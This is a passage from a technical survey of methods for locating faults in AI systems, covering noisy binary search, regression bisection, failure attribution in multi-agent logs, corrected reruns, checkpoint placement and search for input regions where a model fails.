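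*Bayesian noisy binary search* does this by never discarding a candidate:

1. Give each candidate its prior probability.
2. Choose the test that divides the total probability most evenly.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability by the chance of the observed result if the defect were there, then rescale.
4. Repeat until one candidate's probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%.

Suppose results are wrong 10% of the time, and the failure vanishes when the engineers swap A and B. They multiply the probabilities of A and B by 0.9 and the others by 0.1. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.62, B has 0.31, and the other six components share 0.07. If later swaps suggest that the defect is not in A or B, the probabilities of those six can rise again.

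A result that is wrong with probability *p* gives at most

*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information, which is 0.53 bits when *p* is 0.1. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that log₂ *n* / *I*(*p*) tests are enough to search *n* ordered candidates, plus smaller terms that depend on how sure the tester wants to be. If the tester has a prior, its entropy replaces log₂ *n* in the average. Their paper also repairs an influential earlier proof by Ben-Or and Hassidim, which treated certain answers as independent although the choice of questions depended on previous answers. For long lists there is little room for improvement, since *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower limit with the same leading term, apart from a small allowance for the permitted error.

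For 1,000 candidates and tests that are wrong 10% of the time, a bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov guarantees 95% reliability with at most 33 runs on average. Halving with up to five runs per step, stopping each step once the majority is clear, also takes about 33 runs but is only 92% reliable. With up to seven runs per step, it takes 44 runs and is 97% reliable. The guaranteed saving is modest at this size but grows with more candidates and noisier results. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, report that their method needed 2.3 times fewer samples than plain repetition for a billion candidates.

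### When repeating a test doesn't help

*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (Jia, Navidi and colleagues, 2023) studies persistent errors by adding a third entry, a star, to the outcome table. A star means that if the defect is in that place, the first result is a coin toss and every repeat of the test gives the same result. For example, if H is defective, the reply may be so garbled that the judge can't tell whether the refund terms are right. H then has a star in the row for swapping A and B. If the failure seems to vanish in that test, the engineers can rule out C to G, which have a 0 in that row, but not H.

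The engineers can be certain of the answer only if, for every pair of candidates, at least one test always gives one result for the first and the opposite result for the second. If a pair has no such test, unlucky random results could leave both candidates possible, however often the engineers repeat the tests.

When this condition holds, a fast method can produce a fixed sequence of tests for which the expected number of tests is within a factor of order log *m* of the lowest possible, where *m* is the number of candidates. For adaptive testing, the factor is of order *k* + log *m*, where *k* is the most stars in any row or the most in any column, whichever is smaller. A factor of order log *m* is also possible at the opposite extreme, when each test gives definite results for at most about √*m* candidates, though even the best procedure then needs many tests. In experiments with toxic chemicals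 and artificial data, the expected number of tests was typically within 50% of a theoretical minimum for the fixed sequences and within 20% for the adaptive procedures.

These guarantees assume that the tester knows where the stars are and that the coin tosses in different tests are independent. A judge that favours confident replies breaks the independence assumption, because it makes the same mistake whenever a test produces one. The engineers can reduce this risk by separating each pair of candidates with at least one test that doesn't rely on that judge, such as a program that compares the number of days in the reply with the number in the policy.

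### When each candidate gives a different failure rate

In many AI tests, a defect changes how often the system fails, so an entry in the outcome table should be a failure rate, such as 2% or 10%. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* is the problem of choosing tests from such a table, with repeats allowed, until the chance of naming the wrong candidate is below a limit *δ*. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Gan, Jia and Li) gives methods for two versions of this problem. In the partly adaptive version, the tester fixes the order of tests in advance but can stop early. In the fully adaptive version, the tester chooses each test after seeing the previous result.

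The partly adaptive method measures how well a set of tests separates each candidate from all the others. It repeatedly adds the test that most improves this separation, giving extra weight to likely candidates and to those it has nearly separated from the rest. The tester runs each chosen test a set number of times and stops when one candidate explains the results much better than any other.

The fully adaptive method has an expected cost within a factor of order (1/*s*) log(*m*/*δ*) log *m* of the lowest possible. Here *s* measures the smallest difference between the results that two candidates would produce on a test that distinguishes them. For failure rates of 2% and 10%, *s* is about 0.05, so 1/*s* alone contributes a factor of 20 to the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of available tests, which matters in the application that motivated the work, blood tests for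 cancer with tens of candidates and billions of possible tests.

Gan and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, repeating every test until its result was nearly certain and then using a method for reliable tests. They could prove only a weaker guarantee for this approach, and that guarantee worsens faster as the permitted error shrinks. Their final methods beat earlier ones by large margins on simulated data and on real DNA mutation data.

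### Finding the version that caused a regression

A *regression* is a drop in performance from one version of a system to a later one. The cause may be a change to the model, the prompt or the data, which often have separate version histories. If engineers put all the changes in date order, they can *bisect* the combined history, repeatedly halving it to find the change that caused the drop.

Suppose the refund assistant gave wrong terms in 2% of conversations in March and gives them in 10% now. To detect this rise with 80% probability, in a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the engineers need about

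(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.08² ≈ 135

runs of each version. Bisecting 64 changes takes six comparisons with the March version, or 945 runs if they test March once and reuse the results. Even so, they find the right change only about half the time. A comparison recognises a bad version 80% of the time and clears a good one 97.5% of the time, so it is right 89% of the time on average, and 0.89⁶ is about 0.49. To be right 95% of the time overall, they would need about 390 runs per version, or 2,730 in all.

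Most of those runs are avoidable. One run of a version gives at most 0.0225 bits about whether its failure rate is 2% or 10%. Under Gretta and Price's lower limit, a search that is right 95% of the time therefore needs at least 210 runs on average. No method is certain to reach that figure, which also assumes that the engineers know both rates in advance, but the gap is wide enough that they should change how they search. They should measure the March version and the current one carefully, then run small batches on versions near the point that splits the remaining probability in half, updating the probabilities after each batch. The search keeps using results from every version, so no single comparison has to be conclusive.

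Auditors need even fewer runs if they find conversations that fail more often. If the wrong terms appear in half of all answers about late returns, but still in only 2% of them under the March version, about ten runs per version are enough. A better judge also reduces the number of runs needed. If the judge misses 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the observed rates become 6.8% and 14%, and the required runs rise from 135 to 278. The runs must also be independent, because with random word choice switched off, 135 repeats of one conversation may amount to a single observation.

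The failure rate may also rise in several steps, say from 2% to 5% and later to 10%. Gretta and Price designed their method for this case. The engineers choose a target rate, and the search finds two neighbouring versions between which the rate crosses the target, within a set tolerance. However, the method requires that the rate never falls from one version to the next, so a defect that was fixed and later reintroduced could mislead the search.

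### Google's search for faulty changes

Software engineers have long had to search version histories using unreliable tests. *Flake bisect*, a tool for V8, Google's JavaScript engine, works out how many times to repeat a test before it starts to bisect the history. It stops if it can't reach enough confidence, which typically happens with one-in-a-million failures and those that appear only when other tests run at the same time.

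*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a Bayesian system that Google uses on its main code repository. Running every test on every change is impractical, so when a test fails, any of several recent changes may have caused it. The failure may also be a fluke. The system therefore includes "no culprit" among the candidates and uses each test's history to estimate how often it fails when no change is at fault.

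Suppose there are four suspect changes, each with a 0.20 probability of being the culprit, and a 0.20 probability that there is no culprit. The test fails by chance 10% of the time. If it fails on the version that includes the first two changes, the system multiplies the probabilities of the later two changes and "no culprit" by 0.1, then rescales all five to sum to 1. The probabilities of the first two changes rise to 0.43 each, and the other three fall to 0.04 each. If the test passes, the system rules out the first two changes, because Google treats every pass as reliable.

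The production version uses a better prior, which gives more weight to changes in files closely connected to the failing test and sets the probability of "no culprit" from past experience.

Henderson and colleagues compared ten methods on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which had no culprit. They had checked the answers with at least eight reruns at each point. All five Bayesian versions were more accurate than ordinary bisection, whether bisection ran each test one, two, four, six or eight times. The production version was the most accurate, and only single-run bisection needed fewer runs on average. When there was a culprit, the production version found it 97.5% of the time and single-run bisection found it 96.1% of the time. The advantage was much larger when there was no culprit. The Bayesian searches had more extreme run counts on very unreliable tests, and Henderson and colleagues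 suggest not searching for culprits when a test fails by chance more than, say, half the time.

The comparison may favour the Bayesian methods because the checked answers came from Google's Bayesian system. Cases where that system was wrong may be missing from the data.

Teams testing AI systems can't use Google's update unchanged, because their passes are unreliable too. A version of the refund assistant that fails 10% of the time usually passes, and under Google's rule a single pass would permanently rule out the change that caused the defect. The engineers have to use the failure rates of both versions instead. A failure is five times as likely at a 10% failure rate as at a 2% rate, while a pass is only 1.09 times as likely at 2% as at 10%, so it takes about 19 passes to cancel the evidence from one failure.

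## Finding the faulty step in an AI agent's run

When an AI agent fails at a task, any step in its log could be the faulty one, such as searching the web, running a program or passing a result to another agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. *Failure attribution* means finding the earliest decisive mistake and the agent that made it.

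*DeFA* (2026) describes a failed run about film rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieves a table of rankings from the web. At step 16, another agent uses the table to compare two rankings, and step 19 gives the resulting count as the answer. The decisive error is at step 16, and step 19 only passes it on.

If a run contains two unrelated mistakes that would each spoil the answer, correcting only one does not fix the answer, so neither is decisive. In such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*DCFA*, 2026) choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their logs, three agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. At step 8 an agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, at step 9 another passed them on, and at step 12 a third used them to make up a solution. Correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped, but Wang and colleagues choose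 step 12 because correcting it would have helped most.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures, each with a language model as the judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once and names the agent and step at fault. In the second, it reads the log step by step, with the earlier steps in view, and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. The third is binary search, which halves the log repeatedly until one step remains.

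Zhang and colleagues describe binary search in two ways. In their prompt, the judge reads the whole remaining range and outputs which half contains the error. In their pseudocode, it reads only the first half and outputs whether the error is there. The table shows how much the judge reads under each procedure for a log of 32 equally long steps, excluding the instructions in every call.

| Procedure | Calls to the judge | Steps of text read |
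|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 1 | 32 |
| Binary search, reading the whole range | 5 | 62 |
| Binary search, reading the first half | 5 | 31 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 16 | 16 | 136 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 32 | 32 | 528 |

A judge that reads step by step and stops at step 7 makes more calls than either of the other procedures but reads the least text. If it stops late, it reads far more than the others, because it rereads the beginning of the log at every call.

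Measurements show the same reversal. On the longer logs in their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that reading everything at once used 17,106 tokens (word fragments) per log, binary search 34,659 and reading step by step 87,720. Wang and colleagues measured the whole benchmark, in which most logs are short. There, reading step by step used about 9,000 tokens and binary search about 12,000. Reading step by step still took longer, 61 seconds compared with 25 for binary search, probably because it makes more calls. The choice of procedure may therefore depend on whether a team wants to reduce token costs or waiting time.

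### The Who&When benchmark

To test the procedures, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. The questions given to the agents come from two existing collections of real-world tasks for AI assistants. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system that engineers designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps each.

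Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, because they often had to visit the websites an agent had used to see what it had missed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion. They relied on judgement and did not rerun the tasks to check whether their corrections would have made them succeed. When several agents had made mistakes, their guidelines required them to choose the most serious mistake, which is not always the earliest decisive one.

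The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o as the judge. The first figure in each cell is for a judge that knew the right answer to the original question, and the second is for a judge that did not.

| Procedure | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, longer logs | Step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
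| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the faulty agent, and reading step by step was usually best for naming the faulty step. But all three procedures were poor at naming the step. On the short logs, a judge that wasn't given the right answer did worse than random guessing with every procedure. On the longer logs, 7% is only four of 58 logs, so the ranking depends on one or two logs.

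The answers are more useful if a person will check them. On the longer logs, the judge that read everything at once came within five steps of the marked step 43% of the time, more often than either of the other procedures. In those cases, a person starting from its answer would have at most 11 steps to examine. The procedures were also more reliable across many logs than on any single one. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One, so a team could use such totals as a prior for its next search.

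Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures. The judge first read the whole log to name an agent and then went through that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy on the longer logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but took 149,177 tokens per log, more than the two procedures took separately.

### Why binary search disappoints

Finding the faulty step in a 32-step log by repeated halving takes five questions. If the judge answers each one correctly 80% of the time, it gets all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To find the faulty step 90% of the time, it would have to answer about 98% of the questions correctly.

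GPT-4o was probably right well under 80% of the time. The short logs average about nine steps and the longer ones about 52, so binary search needs roughly three questions for a short log and six for a longer one. If every question were equally hard, the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured with the right answer supplied would mean the judge answered about 63% of questions correctly on both sets of logs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Newer judges helped only a little on the longer logs. Wang and colleagues reran the procedure with six of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and step accuracy averaged 25% on the short logs and 8% on the longer ones.

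The questions are hard because the judge must determine from part of a log whether the decisive error has already happened. Suppose a refund agent doesn't check the purchase date at step 6. A judge that reads only steps 1 to 16 can't determine whether the agent will check the date at step 20, which would make the omission harmless. If the judge reads only steps 17 to 32, it may miss the error because the refund follows correctly from a wrong date. Asking again helps little if the judge misreads the same passage every time.

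An earlier method, OmegaPRM, used experiments to guide a binary search for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Researchers at Google, who published it in 2024, cut the solution in the middle and had a model complete it several times from there. If any completion reached the right answer, they assumed the first half was sound and searched the second; otherwise, they searched the first. They used the results to train models that grade reasoning step by step. Later that year, human experts marked the first wrong step in mathematical solutions for the benchmark ProcessBench. Who&When then extended the problem from a single model's reasoning to teams of agents with tools.

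### Later results on the same benchmark

Three papers from September and October 2026 report much higher step accuracy, but they are hard to compare.

| Method | Judge | Right answer supplied | Short logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of dependencies | Best of six for each set | Yes | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| Tracing how the error spread | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Direct prompting | Best of five for each set | Not stated | 52.4% | 39.3% |

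The first row comes from Wang and colleagues. Their judge lists suspicious steps, draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and picks a likely faulty step. A second model then examines the steps connected to it and estimates how much correcting each would improve the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate judge on the short logs and GPT-5 on the longer ones. Averaged over all six judges, accuracy was 44.8% on the short logs and 20.7% on the longer ones. The method took about 32,000 tokens and 300 seconds per log, compared with 6,000 tokens and 15 seconds for reading the log once.

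Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the step where the failure becomes visible and trace its information backwards. They also search for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. Each search contributes at most two suspects, and a judge model, GPT-4o, decides which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Removing the search for loops lowered accuracy on the short logs from 50% to 33%. With three other models as the judge, accuracy was about 40% on the short logs and 25% to 29% on the longer ones. The method also includes rules about who is responsible in common situations, such as when one agent plans and another carries out the plan, so some of its accuracy may come from matching the annotators' conventions.

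For the last row, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to name the faulty step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*). GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the longer ones. However, the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 longer logs, and the longer ones averaged 29 steps instead of 52. A score of 39.3% on 28 logs means 11 correct answers, and with so few logs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The result still suggests that using a better model as the judge may help as much as building an elaborate procedure around an older one.

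Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from the internal activations of seven small open-weight models, using logs with known answers. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step in 48% of the short logs, while the best prompt found it in 14%. They conclude that the models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found that unprocessed activations only partly separate the root cause from other steps, and they trained another model to improve the separation. Their finding is consistent with that of Zheng and colleagues, whose classifier still missed the step in more than 70% of the longer logs.

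All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes as costly and often ambiguous. A judge may also score well for the wrong reason. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a study of other failure-attribution benchmarks in which always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. This strategy did little better than chance on failures where rerunning confirmed the decisive step.

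### Rerunning from a corrected step

A rerun directly tests whether a step was a decisive error. The engineers restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, replace the original action with a corrected one, and let the agent continue. If it now succeeds, the correction may have saved the run. But the agent might also have succeeded on a second try without any correction, so the engineers also need a *placebo* rerun, in which they restore the same state and repeat the original action.

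Comparing a correction with a placebo, a rerun without the correction, can change the conclusion. When *MASIF* (2026) reran failed attempts at mathematical word problems from a suspected step, 42.1% succeeded without correction, and correcting the step did not clearly help more. In four of the seven set-ups it tested, however, correction rescued substantially more runs than the placebo did.

Canale and Soulis built a benchmark on this comparison. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. They kept 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in which the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. Each of 13 models read the full log of a failed run and proposed a replacement for the action at one step. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement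 and five times from the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. A program, rather than a judge, checks success by comparing the final records with the correct ones.

The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, and every model failed to repair the same five runs. Naming the last step no longer worked. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene there, its score fell by 17.1 points.

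A high score shows that the model found a step where one action could make the run succeed. That step may come after the original mistake, if a later action can still undo the mistake's effects. To find the earliest such step, engineers also have to test the steps before it. A failed correction is also ambiguous, because the model may have chosen the right step but the wrong correction.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose its action again at the suspected step and measures how much the results change, so no correction is needed. The method has so far been validated only on artificial cases. It is also likely to struggle with the failures that Canale and Soulis selected, because an agent that makes the same mistake on every attempt will probably choose the same action again.

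The number of reruns needed depends mainly on how often the agent recovers by itself. If the placebo succeeds 4% of the time and the corrected run 55%, about nine runs of each are enough to detect the difference with 80% probability, by the same calculation as for a regression between two versions. If the rates are 42% and 60%, it takes about 117 of each. Testing all 66 steps of an average run with five corrected and five placebo continuations would take 660 reruns. If a judge first reads the log and shortlists four suspect steps, testing only those takes 40.

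Reruns are valid only if the engineers restore everything that affects what happens next. If the agent refunded the wrong order at step 9, correcting the log isn't enough, because the wrong refund is still in the database. Less visible things matter too. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

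The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem. Engineers should replay the original actions and check that they produce the original observations, as Canale and Soulis did before every intervention. Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't know how much such differences would affect a real agent, because they used a fixed sequence of actions without a language model and the final result was the same in every case.

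### Where to place checkpoints

Engineers can make a faulty step easier to find later by checking some steps while the agent works. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) analyses where to put those checks. He asks how many runs it takes to learn whether a particular step tends to go wrong if the only evidence of correctness is whether each run succeeded, which is a slightly different problem from diagnosing one log.

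The final result is weak evidence about early steps because later steps shrink the difference between a good start and a bad one. Suppose a run is either on track or off track, and at each step it has a 5% chance of switching from one to the other. A run that is on track now is more likely to end well than one that is off track, but the gap shrinks by a tenth with every step. After 20 steps the gap is 12 percentage points, and detecting it with 80% probability takes about 260 runs of each kind. After 50 steps it is half a point, and detecting it with the same probability takes about 148,000 runs of each kind.

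In Emadi's general result, *H* is the number of steps in the process and *t* is the step in question. Δ² measures how much a good and a bad version of step *t* differ immediately afterwards, and *η* is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. In the example, *η* is 0.9², or 0.81, because the measure uses squared differences. To tell the two versions apart with a total error of at most *ε*, the number of runs must be at least

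(1 − *ε*)² / (*η*^(*H* − *t*) Δ²).

The required number therefore grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end. Turning the formula round gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance at which *n* runs can still be enough. It is roughly

ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/*η*).

With 10,000 runs, Δ² = 0.2 and *η* = 0.85, the horizon is about 47 steps, so a process of 50 steps needs at least one checkpoint. If *η* is 0.90, the horizon is 72 steps and the final result may be enough. Doubling the number of runs extends the horizon by only four steps in the first case and fewer than seven in the second.

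Checkpoints let engineers judge a step by the next check instead of the final result. If every step obscures the effect of an earlier fault equally, the step furthest from its next check is the hardest to judge. Even spacing makes that longest gap as short as possible. With *m* checkpoints in a run of *H* steps, the gap is *H*/(*m* + 1) steps, rounded up. Three checkpoints in a 64-step run would go after steps 16, 32 and 48.

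Checkpoints should be closer together around steps that blur the difference more. Emadi gives each step a length of ln(1/*η*), using that step's own *η*. Starting from the beginning, the engineers place each checkpoint as far as possible from the last one without the total length between them exceeding about ln(*n*Δ²). This uses the fewest checkpoints possible for a given number of runs.

These results depend on several assumptions. A short summary of the current state, such as "on track", must contain everything from the past that affects later summaries. The two versions being compared must differ at only one step and work the same way at all later steps, and the runs must be independent. Every step must also reduce the difference at least slightly. An agent that sends money to the wrong account and can't get it back may violate this last assumption, because the error remains unchanged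 to the end. In simulations with 20 steps and three checkpoints, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40% to 47% compared with other layouts, but Emadi built those simulations to satisfy his assumptions.

The limit also applies only to what engineers can learn from results, so a judge who can recognise a wrong step by reading it doesn't need to wait for the outcome. In a single failed run, evenly spaced checkpoints help narrow down where an error arose. If the check after step 16 passes and the one after step 32 fails, and both are reliable, the error that the second check caught arose in steps 17 to 32.

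However, evenly spaced checks can come too late to prevent harm, for example if the agent has already cancelled the wrong order before a check halfway through the run. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis put a check before every irreversible action, about 17 per run, and let a supervising model replace one action without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models at diagnosing finished runs, was the weakest of the five supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor than when diagnosing the same runs afterwards, so a team that wants to prevent failures should test its judge on unfinished runs.

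## Finding the kinds of input on which a model fails

An agent's log contains a fixed number of steps, but nobody can list everything customers might ask the refund assistant. Engineers therefore divide the possible inputs into *regions*, such as questions about late returns or questions in Spanish, and treat each region as a candidate. They inspect a region by drawing inputs from it, running the assistant on them and having a judge label each answer right or wrong. Judging is the main expense, so we measure the cost of a search by the number of labels.

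### Drawing the regions

The company's logs are a good place to start, because they contain real requests and show how common each kind is. Engineers can divide these requests by metadata, such as the customer's language or the number of orders on the account. If no recorded field captures the difference, they can compute an *embedding* of each request, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and have a program group nearby requests into clusters. The logs can't contain requests that no customer has made yet. A language model can write test cases for missing requests, but someone has to check that they are realistic and that the expected answers are right.

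A badly drawn region can hide a failure mode, as in the earlier case where a 60% failure rate on a twentieth of requests averaged out to 3% overall. Suppose those requests are questions about two orders. If the engineers treat all refund questions as one region and label six at random, they have only a 17% chance of finding a failure. If they give two-order questions their own region and label six from it, the chance is over 99%. Dividing the questions by product wouldn't help, because every product would have some two-order questions and the model would still fail about 3% of the time in each region. Very narrow regions avoid this problem, but there may be too many of them to label.

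Another weakness of clustering by topic is that a model may fail questions on one topic for unrelated reasons, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROBELLM*. They therefore add a description of the error to each failed question before computing its embedding. This helps sort failures that a search has already found, but it can't help draw the regions at the start, when there are no errors to describe.

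### Dividing the labels between regions

Suppose the engineers have 20 regions and 60 labels. One region fails on 40% of its inputs and the others never fail. Five regions each have a 16% prior probability of being the one that fails, and the other fifteen each have about 1.3%. The table shows how often three ways of dividing the labels would miss the defect.

| Labels in each likely region | Labels in each other region | Missed overall | Missed if in a likely region | Missed if elsewhere |
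|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 12 | 0 | 20.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 10.9% | 4.7% | 36% |

Putting every label on the likely regions is hardly better than ignoring the prior, because the last few labels there have almost nothing left to find. The *n*th label in a region with prior *p* is the first to reveal the defect with probability

*p* × 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹,

as with repeated inspections that can miss. Each label in a region is therefore worth 40% less than the one before. The engineers should keep moving labels to wherever the next one gains more than the one they take away.

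| Label | Gain in a likely region | Gain in another region |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.40% | 0.53% |
| Second | 3.84% | 0.32% |
| Third | 2.30% | 0.19% |
| Sixth | 0.50% | 0.04% |
| Seventh | 0.30% | 0.02% |

With six labels in each likely region and two in each of the others, each label adds at least 0.32%, and one more label anywhere would add at most 0.30%. Moving a label would therefore lose more than it gained, so this is the best division. The mathematician Bernard Koopman derived the general condition in his theory of search, which grew out of wartime work on hunting submarines. If searchers can divide their effort as finely as they like, the marginal gain should be equal in every region they search and no higher in the regions they don't.

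In the example, a likely region is 12 times as likely as another region to contain the defect, so the condition gives it ln 12 / ln(1/0.6), or about 4.9, more labels. Doubling a region's prior adds only 1.4 labels. The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. If the faulty region fails on 10% of its inputs, the difference grows to about 24 labels, which is more than the budget allows, so all 60 labels should go to the five likely regions. The search then misses the defect 42.6% of the time, compared with 58.7% when each likely region gets six labels and each of the others gets two. Since the engineers don't know the failure rate, they can plan for the lowest one that would worry them.

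The engineers should also consider how far they trust the prior. The six-and-two division beats three labels in every region as long as the five favoured regions have at least a 46% chance of containing the defect. If the engineers doubt that the chance is that high, an equal division is safer. In either case, they can take the labels in descending order of gain and stop when they confirm a failure, without using the whole budget.

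### Prompts that fail only sometimes

Because a model's answers vary between runs, even a single prompt can need several labels. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five runs in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured how much this matters by running 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of safety tests, five times each on two small open-weight models. A separate experiment then ran each prompt 150 times.

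| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average but missed at least half of the prompts that could fail. Running every prompt 150 times takes 30 times as many runs, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-run results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The classifier used each prompt's embedding and features of its wording. For Qwen, 40.8% of the tenth it ranked highest later failed, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts, so a tenth of the extra runs found about a quarter of the hidden failures. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 1.87 times as many failures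 as a random tenth.

A much simpler rule did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen and 1.68 times as many for Gemma, so a team could try this before training anything. But the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 checked answers, and one bad grade in 150 runs was enough to count a prompt as failing. Some of the hidden failures may therefore be prompts that the judge tends to misgrade, and the classifier may have learned to predict those too.

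### Letting each label guide the next

Engineers don't have to fix the division of labels in advance. They can use every result to decide where to look next:

1. Label a small, varied set of inputs.
2. Fit a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical model that predicts how badly the system will do on inputs nobody has labelled.
3. Choose inputs that the surrogate expects to fail, or about which it is very uncertain.
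4. Label them, fit the surrogate again and repeat until the budget runs out.

If the engineers chose only the inputs most likely to fail, they would keep returning to the first failure mode they found. Choosing only uncertain inputs would use up labels on places where failure is unlikely. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, combine the two aims with a *Gaussian process*, a surrogate that gives each input *x* a predicted severity *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*). The standard deviation is larger for inputs unlike those already labelled. An input is a possible failure if

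*μ*(*x*) + *βσ*(*x*) ≥ *λ*,

where *λ* is the severity that counts as a failure and *β* sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 2. A familiar kind of question with a predicted severity of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.02 reaches only 0.49, so it doesn't qualify. An unfamiliar one with a prediction of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15 reaches 0.60 and does.

If other models have answered the same questions, ProEval uses their scores to work out which questions models tend to fail together, much as Wan and Wang reused failures from other vision models. Otherwise it relies on embeddings. It can also have a language model write new test cases based on known hard ones. To avoid repeated variants of one failure, ProEval draws a topic first and then a case within that topic. Huang, Zeng and colleagues report failure rates two to five times as high as those of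 other methods that generate tests with language models.

The surrogate's predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the inputs usefully. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, requires a surrogate to rank failures above passes, even on inputs unlike its training data. It also excludes exact repeats of known failures from the count and separately checks how many different failure behaviours the search found. Otherwise, a search could score well by finding one weakness many times.

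### Correcting a cheap proxy

There is often a cheaper test that gives roughly the same answer. For the refund assistant, a small language model could grade thousands of replies while a lawyer grades a few hundred. The small model's grade is a *proxy* for the lawyer's grade, which is the *target*. Trusting the proxy completely would waste the lawyer's time on false alarms and miss the errors that only she would notice.

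Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use target tests to train a surrogate and then adjust its predictions with the proxy. To estimate the severity of failure at input *x*, their method takes *n* similar inputs with both a predicted target score *ŷ* and a proxy score *s*, and *k* further similar inputs with a proxy score only. The estimate is

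(1/*n*) Σ(*ŷ*ᵢ − *βs*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σ*βs*ⱼ, with *β* = [*k*/(*n* + *k*)] × Cov(*ŷ*, *s*)/Var(*s*).

*β* measures how closely the two scores move together. Suppose ten similar inputs have an average predicted score of 0.30 and an average proxy score of 0.20, while 90 others have an average proxy score of 0.30. If the covariance equals the variance, *β* is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.30 + 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.39. The formula raises the estimate because the ten inputs' lower proxy scores suggest that they were easier than typical for their neighbourhood.

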